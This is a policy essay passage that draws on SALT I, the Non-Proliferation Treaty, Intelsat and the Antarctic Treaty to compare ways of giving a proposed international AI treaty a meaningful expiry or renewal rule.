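The Interim Agreement on strategic arms, part of the SALT I accords of 1972, shows both the attraction and the risk of a short term. The five-year agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers each side had on land and at sea. The Soviet Union could have about 2,350 and the United States about 1,710, although the United States had more bombers and could put several warheads on many of its missiles. Congress approved the agreement but asked the president not to accept lower limits than the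 Soviet Union's in any permanent treaty. The short term thus made it easier for the United States to accept unequal numbers.

Both sides also prepared for what might follow. The US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, made his support conditional on money for new submarines and bombers, and the two countries kept adding warheads, which the freeze did not cover. When the agreement expired in October 1977, its successor, SALT II, wasn't ready, but both governments announced that they would keep observing the limits. Their leaders signed SALT II in 1979, but the United States never ratified it, and in 1986 President Ronald Reagan declared that his country would no longer be bound by either agreement.

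Expiry did not set off a sudden race in 1977 because neither side could gain a decisive advantage in a few months, but members of an AI treaty might think they could gain one that quickly.

### Four ways to make "temporary" mean something

Treaty writers can give a time limit force in several ways.

| Rule | If members can't agree on a successor | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic lapse | All limits end | SALT I Interim Agreement | Members may race, or prepare to |
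| Renewal vote | The vote decides whether the treaty continues | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Founders may control or win the vote |
| Fixed successor conference | The old terms continue | Intelsat | Founders can stall |
| Ban on irreversible decisions | The ban continues | Antarctic Treaty | Hard to define and verify |

Automatic lapse puts the most pressure on the founders, but it does so by threatening everyone with the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. A better version would end the founders' privileges at the deadline but keep the limits. The council's powers could pass to a conference where every member has one vote, like the one in the If Anyone Builds It draft, while the training ceiling stayed in force. If the founders got 5 from this fallback, they would still prefer a negotiated successor worth 6. Outsiders would have no reason to panic as the deadline approached, so they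 could refuse an extension. The founders could still withdraw, and they probably would if they valued a world without limits at 12.

Buchanan and Keohane call for continuing consent and suggest periodic reaffirmation of treaties as one way to secure it. Renewal votes fit that suggestion, but the result depends on who votes. If a simple majority were enough, the United States could renew the arrangement alone under the vote weights in Forethought's project. Requiring a separate majority of non-founding members would test whether they still accepted it. A vote every three years would also let them respond to changes in the technology, whereas the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had only one renewal decision, after 25 years, and used it to extend the treaty indefinitely.

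A rule requiring a successor conference is the easiest for founders to accept because it obliges them only to talk, but it can still be useful. Intelsat's rules specified which government had to call the conference, required a report on the options beforehand and set some principles for the outcome. A vague promise of future talks would have helped the Europeans much less. However, a conference can't make up for a shift in power, and with an AI treaty that shift could come before the delegates meet.

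Bans on irreversible decisions deal with that problem more directly. The Antarctic Treaty froze the dispute over who owns Antarctica by providing that nothing a country does there while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. Members of an AI treaty could similarly agree that, until a universal successor existed, nobody would build superintelligence, give AI systems values that later governments could not change, or claim resources in space. Outsiders could then wait without losing the chance to negotiate about what mattered most to them.

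Forethought aims to avoid locking in major decisions "where possible", but puts this aim last in a list ordered roughly from most to least important. If its project moved quickly from AGI to superintelligence, the balance of power could change completely before the renegotiation was due. Forethought has a reason for waiting, since advanced AI could help people design better institutions, but the delay would leave outsiders bargaining with a project that no longer needed anything from them.

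A halt on training more powerful systems makes the founders' promise to share control easier to keep. During the halt, the founders' advantage grows slowly, and countries that make chips or host inspectors still have something to withhold when control is due to be shared.
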